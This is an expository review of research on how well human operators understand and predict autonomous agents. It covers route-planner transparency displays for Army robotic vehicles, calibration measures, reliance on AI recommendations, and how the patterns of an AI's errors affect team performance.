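People who expect a chatbot to gamble as they would may make a similar mistake about a vehicle by expecting it to take the road they would. Most pilots in the search game correctly answered the question about the aircraft's path. A ground vehicle is harder to predict because it has to navigate walls, alleys and threats, and its software chooses between routes in a way few people do.

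### Costs and landmarks

Route-planning software commonly divides a map into small squares, gives each one a cost, and finds the route with the lowest total. One US Army planner uses squares three metres wide. A clear square costs 1 and an obstacle has an infinite cost, so no route can cross it. Possible bombs and signal jammers add costs that fade with distance. Over all the squares that a route crosses:

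cost of route = Σ (movement cost + danger cost)

People rely on memory, landmarks and habit to find their way, rather than adding up squares. According to an article in Scientific American, someone returning to a station pictures its general direction, then the route to the last place they remember, and then looks around for a shopfront or street corner they recognise. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, a 2019 study of 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, found that they took the recommended route when a trip was urgent, but that many otherwise preferred roads they knew. They left the recommended route when it used unfamiliar roads, seemed unsuitable for driving or conflicted with their own experience.

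Suppose a vehicle can reach its destination by a main street or a ring road, and it takes the route with fewer points. Each square of road counts as 1 point, and each square near a suspected bomb counts as 3 more. The main street is 100 squares long, with 20 of them near a suspected bomb, so its total is 100 + (20 × 3) = 160. The ring road is safe but 170 squares long, so its total is 170. The vehicle therefore takes the main street and drives past the suspected bomb. This looks like a malfunction to a soldier who would never pass a bomb if there were another way.

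If the penalty per square is 4, the main street's total is 180 and the vehicle takes the ring road. The switch happens at 3.5, where the vehicle changes its whole route at once instead of shifting gradually away from the bomb. An operator may know that the planner trades distance against danger and still be unable to predict which road the vehicle will take.

### Inferring a mental model from a route

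Researchers can learn something about how people think about terrain by asking them to plan a route across it. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Perelman, Schaefer and Evans compared routes planned by people and by software, studied how the two plan together, and proposed a method for showing where their routes differ. They argue that designers could use those differences to decide what an agent needs to explain.

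People's routes differ too. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, describe an earlier experiment in which people and software generally settled on between two and six kinds of route for a problem. Each could be reasonable, depending on whether someone cared more about speed, say, or safety. They also cite research on infantry company commanders, who typically planned by rules of thumb and could assess the same situation very differently. So a planner that imitated human routes would still surprise many of its operators.

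But the route a person plans shows where they would go themselves, which may differ from where they expect the agent to go. The soldier in the example might choose the ring road while knowing that the vehicle will take the main street. To measure what people expect, researchers have to ask them to draw the route they think the agent will take, then compare the drawing with its actual route.

Researchers can score the difference between a drawn route and the true route by the area between the two lines. If the drawn route runs ten squares to one side of the true route for 100 squares, the error is about 1,000 squares. Perelman, Mueller and Schaefer (2017), in *Evaluating path planning in human-robot teams*, note that researchers have used this measure to study errors, people's memory for paths and how well teams communicate. The measure does not account for what lies between the lines, so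 drawing the route one street too close to a bomb scores as a smaller error than drawing a harmless wide detour.

### Replacing a straight line with the true route

The Army's Warfighter Machine Interface is a screen from which a crew commands robotic combat vehicles. When a crew member clicked on a destination, the original version only drew a line from the vehicle to it. If a town lay in between, the crew could not tell whether the vehicle would drive through its alleys or go around it. The new version, the Transparent Route Planner, draws the path the vehicle will take. It is a *transparency display*, a screen that shows an agent's plan, its reasons or its expected outcomes.

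Perelman and colleagues compared two displays of a vehicle's route, a simple line and the true route, with ten civilian employees of the Army Research Laboratory. Over 25 trials, participants saw the two displays alternately and each time drew the route they thought the vehicle would take. The average error was 6,866 map squares (about six hectares, at three metres to a side) with the simple line and 1,195 (about one hectare) with the true route (p < 0.001). The researchers reported a 319% improvement, but that figure does not follow from these averages, which imply that error fell by about 83%.

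People who saw the true route only had to copy it, so the size of the improvement matters less than it seems to. Perelman and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error came from drawing the route. The more useful result is that people using the old screen were badly wrong about where the vehicle would go.

In a second test, which required more thought, participants saw a route on a map of threats and chose which information the planner had used: ease of movement, signal jammers, possible bombs or all of the threats. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants completed 44 trials, then repeated them with a Comparator Display, a chart of how the route scored on ease of movement and each type of threat. Their performance improved by an average of 15.89% (p = 0.002), and nine of the ten did better.

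This is better evidence that a display can help people understand a planner's reasons. But everyone used the chart second, on problems they had already seen, so practice may explain some of the gain. The gain also fell short of the Army programme's goal of a 25% improvement. Participants found the chart's scale hard to understand, and the researchers later changed it.

Evans, Hill and Pomranky (2015) tested similar aids on the same interface in *Investigating the Usefulness of Soldier Aids for Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. Eight active-duty US soldiers ran 16 simulated missions, with and without displays of what a robot perceived and where it planned to go. With the displays, they took manual control less often but did not find more of the simulated roadside bombs. Evans and colleagues suggest that the soldiers intervened less because they could predict the robot better. That is plausible,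 but they might also have intervened less because the detailed displays made the robot look competent.

### Plan, reasons and expected outcome

An agent could display more than its route. In 2014, the Army researcher Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed the *situation awareness-based agent transparency model* to help designers decide what else to include. It is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next, and it has a level of information to support each of these.

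| Level | What the agent displays | What the search aircraft might display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | "Flying to the north-west quarter" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it has considered | "That quarter leads by eight unknown targets" |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Arrival in 12 seconds, probably with some damage" |

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the levels of transparency as independent, so a designer can use one without the others. Bhaskara (2017) points out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, that an operator in a hurry may need only the plan and the expected outcome.

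Questions about what an agent is doing now test situation awareness, which an operator can have without an accurate mental model.

### Questions about an unmanned ground vehicle

Boyce, Chen and colleagues ran an early test of the model in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015). Forty-five college students watched an icon of an unmanned ground vehicle move along a fixed route with a squad of soldiers, with 15 assigned to each of three displays. The first display showed the condition of four resources, such as the battery and communications. The second added coloured zones where shelling, jamming or difficult terrain might affect the vehicle. The third added the expected condition of the resources at the end of the route, and marked which zones were uncertain.

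The researchers asked eight questions, 18 times each, over six scenarios. The table gives the average percentage scores.

| Question | Status only | Zones added | Predictions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92.4 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Which were last reduced? | 79.3 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| Which is the least concern? | 81.7 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| How many stops for questions so far? | 63.3 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
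| When did the status last change? | 59.5 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 60.8 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| What hazard did the vehicle last cross? | 37.1 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Why did the resources fall? | 30.8 | 85.5 | 79.2 |

The large differences are all in the last three rows, where the comparison is unfair because the first group's display had no zones. The right answer for that group was "I don't know", and the researchers left these questions out when they compared all three groups. If they scored "I don't know" as correct, the 30.8% in the last row means that students usually picked a cause they had no way of knowing.

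On the four questions that the researchers compared across all groups, the averages were 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. A combined test found some difference between the groups (p = 0.014), but no single-question comparison was significant after correction for multiple tests. The second and third groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.978).

All eight questions were about the present or the past, so the result does not show that the predictions given to the third group were useless. Few in that group seem to have wanted them, though. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 named the current status icon and nobody named the predicted one. Boyce and colleagues thought the study was better treated as a pilot for later work because its groups were small.

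### The Autonomous Squad Member experiments

In later experiments, the Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies, chose whether to press on, reroute or take cover, and displayed its main motive, such as saving time. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 people monitor it while they also watched a virtual environment for threats. Each person used four displays in varying order. One showed the plan, another added reasons, a third also added predictions, and the most detailed also added the robot's uncertainty.

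People were best at predicting what would happen to the robot next when they had the third display, which improved on both the first and the second. They also understood the robot's reasons better with the third display than with the second. They knew its current state about equally well with all four displays. The gains were modest, as the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and people reported no more workload with the fuller displays.

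The second of these results doesn't fit the transparency model well. Both displays showed the robot's reasons, but people understood those reasons better when they could also see its predictions. Perhaps "saving time" is easier to understand as a reason when people can see how much time the robot expects to save. If so, information at one level helps people understand another, and a designer can't assume that each level will produce its own kind of understanding.

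*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (2016), a conference paper, had already reported the same pattern, with awareness best when the display included predicted outcomes. It used the same four kinds of display and the same two tasks, so the two papers may not be independent evidence. Neither shows that people could predict the robot unaided, because the display that helped them included the robot's own predictions.

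### More information can make things worse

Bhaskara found only five studies comparing levels of transparency, and judged their results unclear on how much information, or what kind, to show operators. Showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding still more information lowered it in two of the studies.

In one of those two studies, participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. They made better route choices when the agent's message gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the message also said that the report was an hour old, the benefit disappeared. Participants presumably had to decide whether the fog would still be there, and the agent did not help them do so. In a follow-up, participants had information about both routes. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* concludes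 that RoboLeader's reasons in that experiment hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

Similar experiments have also produced conflicting results. In two studies, students chose between an agent's plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Fuller displays slowed them down only in the second study, which had a slightly different interface. When the displays included information about uncertainty, ratings for ease of use were higher in the first study but lower in the second.

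Some of this disagreement arises because studies define "high transparency" differently. It meant showing predicted outcomes in some of Bhaskara's five studies, uncertainty in another, and the age of a report in the RoboLeader study. There is no reason to expect these to have the same effect. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, so most of this literature covers what people decided and how they felt about the agent, and provides little evidence about what they understood.

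### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

The strongest reason for caution comes from three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two, displays showed what automation was doing in individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks, which block an action when conditions make it unsafe. These displays appeared to improve the crews' performance.

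In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures itself, and the crews followed its work on dedicated agent displays. This setup is much closer to working with an autonomous teammate, and the benefit did not appear again. Skraaning and Jamieson do not conclude that the displays did harm, but they advise developers not to assume that a principle that works for components will also work for agents.

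The third experiment seems to have changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so either could explain the result. An operator can take in a controller's state at a glance because it is a single fact, but to follow an agent through a procedure, a crew has to keep track of a sequence of actions and compare it with what they would have done. A better display might help, or perhaps no display can make up for having to watch work they used to do themselves.

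This result deserves more weight than a single experiment usually would, because the Autonomous Squad Member and RoboLeader studies used simulations simpler than a full control room. More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) also studied automated procedures in a simulated nuclear plant, but they examined how the level of automation affects workload and trust, not what the automation should display.

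### Does a display teach operators anything?

A display of the agent's true route could improve an operator's mental model, or it could make one unnecessary while the display is on. To find out which, researchers would have to let people work with the display, then remove it and ask them to predict the agent's route on new maps. None of these experiments reported such a test.

The Army route study came close, unintentionally, to testing whether examples teach people how the planner works. Participants alternated between the two screens, so each saw about a dozen true routes in between trials with only the simple line. If they had learned from those routes, their drawings without the display should have improved. The researchers did not report whether this happened, but the average error without the display was still nearly six times as large as with it. That suggests people learned little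 they could use, though a dozen routes may be too few to learn from.

If half of the participants in the Comparator Display test had used the chart first and then worked without it, their later scores would have shown whether they had learned to recognise a route that avoids jammers. The tank game came closer to such a test, and its participants did not clearly get better at predicting the agent.

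For many jobs, it may not matter whether the operator learns how the agent plans. A driver who can see the planned route on a screen doesn't need to work it out, and an accurate display is more reliable than memory. The operator's own understanding matters when the display is missing or out of date. If a vehicle meets a blocked street after its radio link has failed, the screen still shows the old route, and the crew has to guess which way the vehicle went instead. The crew can at least narrow down where to look if it knows the planner will accept some danger to save distance, but it has little to base a guess on if it has only ever followed the route on the screen.

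## Do operators know where their understanding stops?

A crew that has lost radio contact with its vehicle can partly make up for a poor mental model if it knows the model is poor. It can search both streets the vehicle might have taken, whereas a crew that feels sure of the wrong street will search only that one. Operators' calibration can therefore matter as much as their accuracy.

### Computing calibration

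To measure calibration, a researcher asks people how sure they are of each answer and compares their confidence with their results. On a question with two options, 50% means a pure guess. The simplest measure is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share correct

Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, each answer ten two-choice questions about the search aircraft and get five right. Ana is 80% sure of every answer, so her overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Ben is 50% sure of every answer, so his overconfidence is 0 and he is calibrated, even though he is no more accurate than Ana.

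Another common measure, the *Brier score*, averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Each of Ana's right answers adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so her average is 0.34. Each of Ben's answers adds 0.25, right or wrong, so his average is 0.25.

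Ben is calibrated, but he has no idea which of his answers are right. Suppose a third operator, Cara, also gets five right, and is 90% sure of those five and 50% sure of the rest. Her average confidence is 70%, which makes her overconfident by 0.20, but her Brier score is 0.13, the best of the three. Cara can watch the aircraft closely in the situations she is unsure about and do her own work in the others, while Ben would have to watch it all the time. Cara knows where her understanding stops, and a researcher who reports only the average gap between confidence and accuracy would miss that.

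Short tests are a problem here too. Someone who is right 80% of the time would get five or fewer answers right out of ten about one time in 30, so Ana's result is fairly good evidence that she is overconfident. But on a three-question quiz, the same person would get at most one right about one time in ten.

### Three meanings of the word

Researchers use "calibration" for at least three things. It can mean that people's confidence in their predictions of an agent matches how often those predictions come true. The scores for Ana, Ben and Cara measure this kind. It can also mean that people's estimate of how often the agent is right matches its real success rate. "Trust calibration" usually means that people go along with the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

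An operator can do well on one of these and badly on another. A pilot might know that the aircraft makes a good choice nine times out of ten without knowing which target it will choose next. Another might predict every choice but misjudge how many are good. A third might overrule the aircraft at all the right moments by checking everything it does, without holding any particular beliefs about it.

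### Tests that asked people how sure they were

No test of how well people understand an autonomous teammate seems to have produced a calibration score. The published results of the search-game quiz and the autopilot test count right and wrong answers but don't include a confidence rating for each. Two prediction tasks come closer, but their participants watched a machine rather than working alongside it.

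The self-driving car experiment by Huang and colleagues combined correctness and a confidence rating from 1 to 7 into a single score. A rating of 6 counted as 6 if the person had picked the right path and as −6 if they hadn't. Someone who got four of six questions right and rated their confidence 6 on all of them would average 2 points, and so would someone who got five right and rated their confidence 3 each time.

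The merged score also rewards overstating confidence. If a person has a probability p of being right and reports confidence c, their expected score is pc − (1 − p)c, or (2p − 1)c. When p is above 0.5, this increases with c, so a person who is 60% likely to be right does best by claiming to be completely sure. Under the Brier score, the same person does best by reporting 60%.

The experiment's warning about one-sided examples could therefore mean two things. People who had only seen the car merge in front may have made more mistakes than people who had seen neither strategy, or they may have made the same mistakes with more confidence.

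The other test comes from *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022). A simulated robot delivers packages and is penalized three times as much for crossing mud as for taking a step, so it will take two extra steps to avoid mud, but not four. A person who has seen only the two-step detour knows that the robot avoids mud, but not how long a detour it will take. If they know the limits of what they have seen, they will be sure about two-step detours and unsure about longer ones.

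Lee and colleagues asked people to predict the robot's behaviour in new environments, and calculated how difficult each prediction should be given what a learner could have inferred from the robot's demonstrations. People performed worse and were less confident on the harder tests. This is the best direct sign that people can sense when a situation goes beyond what they know about an agent, but it doesn't show that they are calibrated. For example, someone could be 95% sure on easy tests and right 80% of the time, and 75% sure on hard tests and right 40% of the time. They would be less confident on the hard tests but still badly overconfident.

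### Estimating how often an AI is right

The evidence on people's beliefs about an AI's success rate is better. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people recruited online answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI and human partners with roughly equal accuracy.

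A third of the participants never learned the real scores. They expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they thought they had answered correctly themselves, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. The other participants saw the real scores after every set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. In the last set, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

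To find out what people believed about the AI's strengths, the researchers used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, a score depends on the difference between ability and difficulty:

score = f(ability − difficulty)

The method normally estimates a student's ability from the student's scores. Kelly and colleagues instead applied it to people's guesses about their partner's scores, to estimate how able people thought their partner was. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted people's later guesses somewhat better than a version with one general ability. It typically assigned a probability of about 0.18 to the guess a person actually made, compared with 0.16 for the simpler version and 0.08 for choosing at random among the 13 possible scores. So people noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others.

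People expected an AI's performance on one topic to predict its performance on others far more than they did for a person, though the real patterns were similar for both. After 16 rounds of feedback, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average. This mistake would be dangerous for an operator. A pilot could judge an aircraft's general ability fairly well and still trust it too much at the one thing it does badly.

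People also misjudged themselves. Those with a weak partner outscored it by about three points on average, but by the end they rated themselves about level with it. These results don't measure how sure people were of their estimates. Participants also saw only their partner's scores, whereas an operator sees the agent at work and might learn more from that.

### Changing one's mind about an AI

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each of ten trials per task, people either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

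People carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the AI was the same each time and a poor result at one task is some evidence that a system is poor in general. But carryover can mislead operators whose agent is, for example, good at navigation and bad at recognizing weapons.

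Within a task, people changed their minds in the right direction but too little. The researchers had asked them beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right or wrong, and used Bayes' rule to work out how far each person's estimate should move after each answer. The estimates actually moved about 52% as far. For example, someone whose own replies implied that one mistake should lower their estimate from 70% to 63% would typically lower it to about 66%. People therefore seem to have learned more slowly than they expected to. The true shortfall may be smaller, because errors in estimating each person's ideal step would also make the movement look too small.

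Operators need to know when an AI is likely to be right, as well as how often it is right on average. The AI's stated confidence could help, but only if operators know how to interpret it. In one condition of an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. An operator who trusted that AI more when it reported high confidence would rely on it at the wrong times, even if they knew its overall accuracy exactly.

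### Explanations that feel like understanding

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people evaluated a language model's answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

This is like raising Ben's confidence from 50% to 80% on every question. His average confidence would now be too high, and he would know no more than before about which answers were right. If he had started out underconfident, the longer explanation would have improved his average calibration by accident.

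*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that people find it hard to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely having read a fluent one. This is plausible and fits Towers and colleagues' finding that people's ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to their accuracy. But Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence in the model's answers, which is a belief about when the AI is right. It is a separate question whether operators who read a clear document about an aircraft become too sure of their predictions about it. Adding a confidence rating to a quiz would be an easy way to test this.

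### Relying on agents that are sometimes wrong

Military researchers have mostly studied calibration through reliance, by giving people an agent that makes mistakes and counting how often they follow it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a group of uncrewed vehicles with an agent that proposed a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. In three missions out of eight, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so someone who always chose it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

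People performed better and trusted the agent more when the display showed more of its reasoning. The fuller displays may have helped them see what the agent had failed to consider. Or people may have picked the better plan by comparing each one with the commander's wishes, which requires knowing about the mission but not about the agent.

The RoboLeader convoy experiments give more detail about people's mistakes. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the first experiment, in which 60 people each received 18 suggestions to change route, 12 right and six wrong. The table gives averages for the three groups of 20.

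| What the agent's message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | Trust rating, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suggestion alone | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| The suggestion and a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| The suggestion, a reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People who saw a reason rejected 81% of the wrong suggestions and still accepted 91% of the right ones, so they had not just become more sceptical of everything. People who saw the suggestion alone rejected only 46% of the wrong ones, and six of the eight participants who accepted every wrong suggestion were in that group. The group that made the best decisions gave the agent the lowest trust ratings, so a designer who chose the display with the highest ratings would have picked the wrong one. The difference in trust was statistically significant only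 in comparison with the group that also saw the age of the information.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) varied the AI's accuracy. Participants decided whether a probe should attempt to land on Mars, received the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. For 90 people, the AI was always right. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather, which the researchers didn't reveal. Only some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry.

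With the less accurate AI, people who had this information were less likely to accept wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006). Their agreement with those recommendations fell towards 40%, so even the best-informed people still accepted many. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the information gave people a better mental model of the AI. But someone who can see a dust storm over the landing site can reject a bad recommendation without having noticed that the AI tends to fail in storms. The researchers could have settled this by asking participants when they expected the AI to be wrong. People's trust in the AI's abilities did not differ significantly with the information they had (p = 0.48).

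The paper also describes 60% agreement as the ideal with an AI that is right 60% of the time. This target has the same flaw as judging Ben by his average. A person who agreed with a random six recommendations out of ten would meet it exactly but be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Agreeing every time would do better, at 60%. The researchers also report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, and those figures are much more informative.

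### Why reliance does not reveal belief

Wright and colleagues call the acceptance of wrong suggestions complacency, but they admit that its cause is unknown. Operators might accept a wrong suggestion because they have lost track of the task, or because they recognize that they know too little to overrule the agent. In the second case, they understand their own limits rather well. The instructions also stated that the agent's alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so a participant in doubt could sensibly take it.

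Reliance also depends on what else the operator can see. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that participants in the follow-up experiment, who had information about both routes, rejected more of the agent's suggestions than those in the first, regardless of how much of the agent's reasoning they saw. Both groups may have believed the same things about the agent, and the second may have rejected more suggestions only because it had more information to check them against.

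People's opinion of their own competence also matters. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. They could have done this even with an accurate view of the AI.

Biswas and colleagues recorded people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy, their self-confidence and their reliance on the AI separately, so their data allow a rough estimate of how the first two relate to reliance. Each 10-point increase in the AI's believed accuracy raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, while each 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. On these estimates, someone who thinks the AI is right 50% of the time is as likely to use it as someone who thinks it is right 80% of the time, if the first person is also about 37 points less confident in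 their own ability. A researcher who saw only their choices would conclude that they held the same view of the AI.

Low reliance is just as ambiguous. Some pilots in the search game avoided the aircraft's automatic mode because they knew they didn't understand it, which is good calibration. But their commands would look the same if they had wrongly believed that the mode worked badly. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could pause the game before a move and ask the pilot where the aircraft will go, how sure they are, and how likely the move is to be good. The pilot's next command would then show how they act on those beliefs.

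## Does a more accurate mental model make the team perform better?

An accurate mental model improves a team's results only if it leads the operator to predict correctly, the prediction leads to a better division of work, and the better division affects the outcome. For example, a pilot can predict the aircraft's next move correctly, give a command that fits the prediction, and still score no higher.

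For a more accurate mental model to improve performance, it has to help people predict what the agent will do, the predictions have to change what people do, and those changes have to improve the result. Any of these steps can fail. In the tank game, people who knew that the agent maximized its score often couldn't tell which enemy it would attack. A pilot who correctly predicts that the aircraft will go north-west gains nothing from the prediction if they were going to fly south-east anyway. And a better division of work may barely improve the score, as in the search game, where all three groups had similar scores.

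A small gain is also hard to detect. Suppose understanding the aircraft saves a pilot four seconds per round, which is worth 60 points if the team earns the time bonus. Scores in the search game had a standard deviation of about 215 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the researchers would have needed about 200 people in each group instead of 20. Similar scores in a small experiment are therefore weak evidence that understanding the aircraft doesn't help.

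### Learning when an AI makes mistakes

Some of the clearest evidence that understanding an AI teammate improves team performance comes from a task with few steps between understanding the AI and performing well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to decide whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents if they accepted a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents if they accepted a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

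The researchers generated the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, only to recognize when Marvin was wrong. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts every answer earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as one who always presses "compute". A worker who knows exactly when Marvin errs earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents.

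On average, workers got closer to the best possible earnings as they went on. One worker's Marvin failed on small circles. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she worked out that colour didn't matter and made no more errors.

Bansal and colleagues varied Marvin's error rule across conditions, with 25 workers in each. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two kinds, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by its rule, workers still improved, though they found it harder to trust Marvin when it was right. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of workers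 who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

That last result may partly reflect caution rather than a failure to learn. When Marvin made errors on both sides of the rule, accepting its advice on the safer objects earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed on them. A worker could have noticed the pattern and still decided that an average gain of one cent wasn't worth the risk of losing 16.

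The experiment shows that the form of an AI's errors affects how well people work with it. It is weaker evidence that better beliefs cause better results, because the researchers inferred workers' beliefs from the same choices that determined their pay. Workers also had no way to earn money except by understanding the AI, so the task nearly guaranteed a link between understanding and performance. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but this probably also removed some who had tried and failed to learn.

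*Navigating AI Errors*, published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in July 2026, revisits how different error patterns affect human-AI teams and notes that little earlier research had compared them. The advice to build agents with simple, consistent errors therefore rests on few direct comparisons.

### Working around a hidden weakness

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) tested the whole chain in a more realistic task. Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the strategy game StarCraft II. In a small custom version of the game, they could control all their soldiers themselves or hand some over to an AI trained by reinforcement learning.

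The researchers had secretly made the AI fail under certain conditions. For example, if there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers, the AI stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. Such failures affected about a third of the waves of attackers.

At first, many players formed beliefs that were badly wrong and hard to change. Some saw a few failures, called the AI terrible and didn't want to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Players also invented human motives for simple behaviour, such as thinking the AI was scared of big enemies when it was just attacking the nearest one.

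The researchers then taught the players with replays that showed what the AI had done and which conditions had caused it. Players read the explanations aloud, reflected on what they meant, and compared examples of good and bad play. Afterwards, they understood the AI better and scored higher. They used it more when it would do well and less when it would fail. Some also moved their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that the AI would keep working, which they could not have done if they had known only that it failed in a third of waves.

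This is better evidence for the chain than the assembly line, because Druce and colleagues tried to change players' beliefs and measured both beliefs and performance in the same people. But players always received the explanations last, after they had played alone and with the AI, so practice may have contributed. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, which counts against practice as the main cause. The paper only summarizes the results, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The failures were also unusually easy to exploit, since each could be described in one sentence and prevented by moving some soldiers.

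### Is a simpler agent a better partner?

Druce and colleagues suggest that a simple, consistent and less capable AI may make for a better team than a complex and more capable one. Their experiment didn't test this, because it didn't compare the two kinds.

The assembly-line payments show when a less accurate AI could be the better partner. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time but its errors are unpredictable, so a worker accepts everything and earns 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents per object. Another is right only 80% of the time, but the worker knows exactly when it fails and earns 3.2 cents. If a mistake cost 4 cents instead of 16, the worker would earn 3.2 cents with either AI, and if it cost less than 4, the worker would earn more with the more accurate one. The argument for a simpler agent is therefore strongest where mistakes are serious and the operator has a reliable way to do the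 job without the agent.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) tried to build such a partner. They simulated a person who accepts an AI's advice when the AI is confident enough and otherwise solves the case alone. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and solving a case alone carried a half-point penalty. The person never made mistakes when working alone, so the best strategy was to accept advice only when the AI was at least 75% confident.

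The researchers then retrained AIs to maximize the team's expected score, which gives more credit for a correct answer when the AI is more confident in it. As they had predicted, this usually raised the expected score and lowered the AI's own accuracy. But the points the team would actually have earned fell on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On two of them, the average fell to exactly 0.5 points per case, what the person would earn by solving every case alone. The retrained AI was apparently never confident enough on those two datasets to be useful. The simulation shows that the most accurate AI isn't always the best partner, but giving up accuracy can easily produce a worse one.

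### Explanations that helped novices and slowed experts

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured understanding and performance in two separate experiments in the building game Minecraft. A robot collected materials and made tools and parts while a person built a house from 89 pieces. The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, one showed the robot's current action in a short phrase, and one showed the robot's *decision tree*, a diagram of the conditions that led to each action.

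In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand how the robot made decisions, and the tree helped more than the phrase. Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the robot would do (p < 0.05).

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, once with each display. The researchers classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the display also showed how the robot guessed what they were doing.

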